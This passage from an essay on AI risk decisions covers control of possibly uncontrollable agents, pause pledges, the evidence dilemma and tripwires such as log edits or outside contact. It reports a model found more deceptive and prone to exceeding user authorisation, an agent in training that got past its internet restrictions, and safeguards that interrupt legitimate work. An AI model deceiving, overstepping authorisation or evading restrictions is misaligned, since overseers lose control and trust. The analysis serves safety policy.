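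Anthropic came closer to applying the rule to control in February 2026. Its policy at the time required a detailed argument about misalignment once a model could fully automate entry-level AI research. Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't, but found this increasingly hard to rule out with confidence. It had therefore committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. So doubt about ability led to an investigation of control, though a report doesn't restrict the model.

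The closest case so far is OpenAI's largest planned training run. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, the company said it was holding the run back while smaller ones helped to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". Nobody had shown that the resulting model would resist its overseers, so the company was acting on doubt. It restarted the run ten days later, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. OpenAI didn't specify in either announcement how much evidence of alignment would be enough, so outsiders can't tell whether it had become more confident in the model or had only strengthened the controls around it.

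Companies may find the rule harder to apply to control because nobody can rule out that a capable model is uncontrollable, so no capable model would ever be exempt. With hacking, "we cannot rule it out" applied to very few models in 2026 because most were clearly below the Critical level.

A more practical version is to assume that any capable model might resist control, and to match the safeguards to the damage it could do if it did. OpenAI reasons roughly this way when it argues that Astra, if misaligned, could cause harm through its hacking skills even without a malicious user. An agent that can only read files would then need far fewer precautions than one with the coding agent's access, even though nobody knows whether either is controllable.

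OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, a few weeks before its planned release. This does not seem to be another example, because Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that tests had found more deception than in its predecessor and a tendency to go beyond what users had authorised. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model had also become less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up on hard tasks, and OpenAI had to choose between persistence and staying within bounds.

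OpenAI was acting on evidence here, so it didn't need a rule about uncertainty. Sam Altman described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business, as thezvi notes, and any sensible company holds back a product that fails its tests. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will look for the cause and then train the same base model further, rewarding the correct behaviour. If the next version passes the tests that this one failed, OpenAI will face a harder decision, because it won't know whether it fixed the fault or hid it.

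### Objections to acting on doubt

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a strict precautionary principle forbids everything, including doing nothing, because any choice might cause serious harm. In 2002, during a famine, Zambia's government refused genetically modified maize from the United States because it wasn't satisfied that the maize was safe. Americans had been eating such maize for years, and the government's precaution put hungry people at risk.

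The rule used here avoids this problem because it counts the benefit as well as the loss. Precautionary treatment can also allow a company to run an agent it would have to reject if the only options were running it as is or not at all. The agent discussed earlier, for example, has a risk of either 0.01% or 1%. If tighter controls used up a fifth of its benefit but cut either risk to a tenth, the average loss would be about 0.5 and the remaining benefit 0.8, so the company should run the agent under those controls. This conclusion depends on the controls cutting the risk to a tenth, which they may not do if the agent resists them.

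Very small chances of enormous harm cause more trouble for the rule. In a story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an unarmed mugger offers Pascal a reward the next day in exchange for his wallet. Pascal is almost certain that the man is lying, but the mugger keeps raising the reward until handing over the wallet has the better average outcome. Someone could also claim a one in a trillion chance that a new spreadsheet program will lead to human extinction, then count enough future people to justify banning it. Worley's argument is open to this abuse because Worley describes the loss from unsafe AI as "astronomically large", and if *L* has no limit, no risk is small enough to accept.

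As with the dropped pencil, an equally invented chance that the program will prevent a disaster cancels this one out. A small probability should count only if someone can explain how the harm would happen and give some evidence for it. Philosophers haven't agreed on how much evidence is enough. The company doesn't need an answer, because its assessors put the chance that the agent is uncontrollable at 10%, and the loss is $1 billion.

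Delay can also lead to deaths, or at least leave people unprotected. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reports that Astra's safeguards may mistake legitimate work for misuse and interrupt it, including work unrelated to hacking. OpenAI acknowledges that this can affect people who defend computer systems. If a hospital's engineer can't use Astra to find a flaw, a criminal with other tools may find it first. This harm makes the safeguards less beneficial overall, but it is a reason to adjust them rather than to wait for proof of danger.

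### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A developer that holds back may also hand the lead to a less careful rival. Anthropic gave this reason in February 2026 when it changed its best-known promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had set out the safeguards needed at each level of capability and committed the company to pausing if it couldn't provide them, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Semafor reports that an executive saw no sense in making commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

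Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) commits the company to delaying a highly capable model only in certain situations. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its serious competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until it matches them. It makes no promise to wait in the situation that worries it most, a close race against careless rivals. In April the company clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it thought fit.

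The argument depends on how a pause would affect the other developers. Suppose five developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is about 4.9%. If one pauses, it drops to about 3.9%, so pausing helps even if nobody follows. Pausing increases the total risk only if it raises the risk from each of the other four from 1% to more than about 1.25%.

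Anthropic thinks something like this could happen, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and a careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It has some evidence that it influences other developers, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one. But that first policy was the stricter version, so the evidence may equally suggest that firm promises spread. A competitor's behaviour also doesn't excuse the coding company, because a rival running a dangerous agent on its own network doesn't make the company's agent any safer.

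thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that Anthropic has given up firm barriers and will now rely on arguments that seem reasonable to Anthropic, though he appreciates its honesty about this. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence from inside the company, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the text had warned it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. That is a fair correction, but it also means that the old promise gave the public less protection than many people thought. A pledge to pause matters most when pausing is expensive, and this is also when a company has most reason to revise it.

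### The evidence dilemma

Anthropic's uncertainty about biological risks was enough to justify its own safeguards, but it found this uncertainty a weak basis for asking other companies and governments to act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an evidence dilemma in which governments often have to choose between acting on weak evidence and waiting for better evidence.

The dilemma is worst when a measure is hard to undo and produces no information. A permanent ban on a kind of model is an example, because people learn little about models that nobody builds. A law that requires companies to report every escape from a test environment for the next three years is easier to defend. It costs little, produces the missing evidence, and lapses unless legislators renew it. The Report makes no policy recommendations, but it observes that AI systems change quickly while evidence about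 their risks emerges slowly. By the time the evidence is conclusive, it may therefore describe systems that hardly anyone still uses.

### Deciding beforehand what would end the claim

The coding company can limit the harm from a mistake by giving the agent access in stages, but a small first stage may still be unsafe. Suppose again that the agent has a 10% chance of being uncontrollable, and that an uncontrollable one would cause the disaster at some random point in the year. A trial of 10,000 live sessions is one hundredth of the year's use, but it has a 0.1% chance of disaster, which is the limit for the whole year. The first stage therefore has to make any harm reversible as well as being small. The company could let the agent work on copies of its programs, on machines with no outside connection, and add real access only after learning something from each stage.

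An approval should also have an expiry date. If the company's claim lapses when the supplier updates the model in March, someone has to argue for running the new version. Otherwise, the new version runs unless someone notices the update and objects. But an approval that expires too often may be renewed without proper checks. Anthropic used to require a full round of tests every three months, then extended this to six to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. It now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

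The company also needs to decide in advance which findings would withdraw its claim before the expiry date. For example, it could suspend every session if:

- a session contacts an outside server or another session
- engineers find an action that the monitor didn't record
- the shutdown command takes more than a minute to stop a session
- the agent edits or switches off a log.

Suppose the claim only just meets the limit, with a 0.1% chance that the agent is uncontrollable. Suppose also that 30% of uncontrollable agents, but only 1% of controllable ones, would edit a log during the year. If the agent edits a log, the chance that it is uncontrollable rises to about 2.9%, which is 29 times the limit. A controllable agent would have a 1% chance of triggering this rule by mistake each year, at an average cost of at most $10,000 a year, which is small compared with a loss of $1 billion.

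People who wait until something happens before deciding what it means tend to explain it away. NASA's design rules didn't allow debris to hit the space shuttle, but foam from the fuel tank hit it on many flights. Each safe landing made it easier to treat the foam as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a piece of foam made a hole in *Columbia*'s wing, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts.

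The findings also have to be easy to recognise. Anthropic found that its thresholds for dangerous abilities were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected, so its staff could be unsure whether a model had crossed one. By contrast, whoever is on shift can usually tell whether a session has contacted an outside server.

Staff also have to act quickly on what they see. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got past its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. According to Mint, the monitoring system alerted staff after 15 minutes, but the training run did not stop until about two and a half hours later. The coding company, at an average of 114 sessions an hour, would start about 285 more sessions during a delay that long.

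The company also has to remain able to stop using the agent. If it dismisses its programmers because the agent does their work, a suspension in June could leave nobody able to fix its software, and managers would find reasons to ignore the log. The company should keep enough programmers to manage without the agent for as long as a new safety case would take. A new safety case would be needed because training the agent not to edit logs would also make the log test less informative about whatever had led the agent to edit them.
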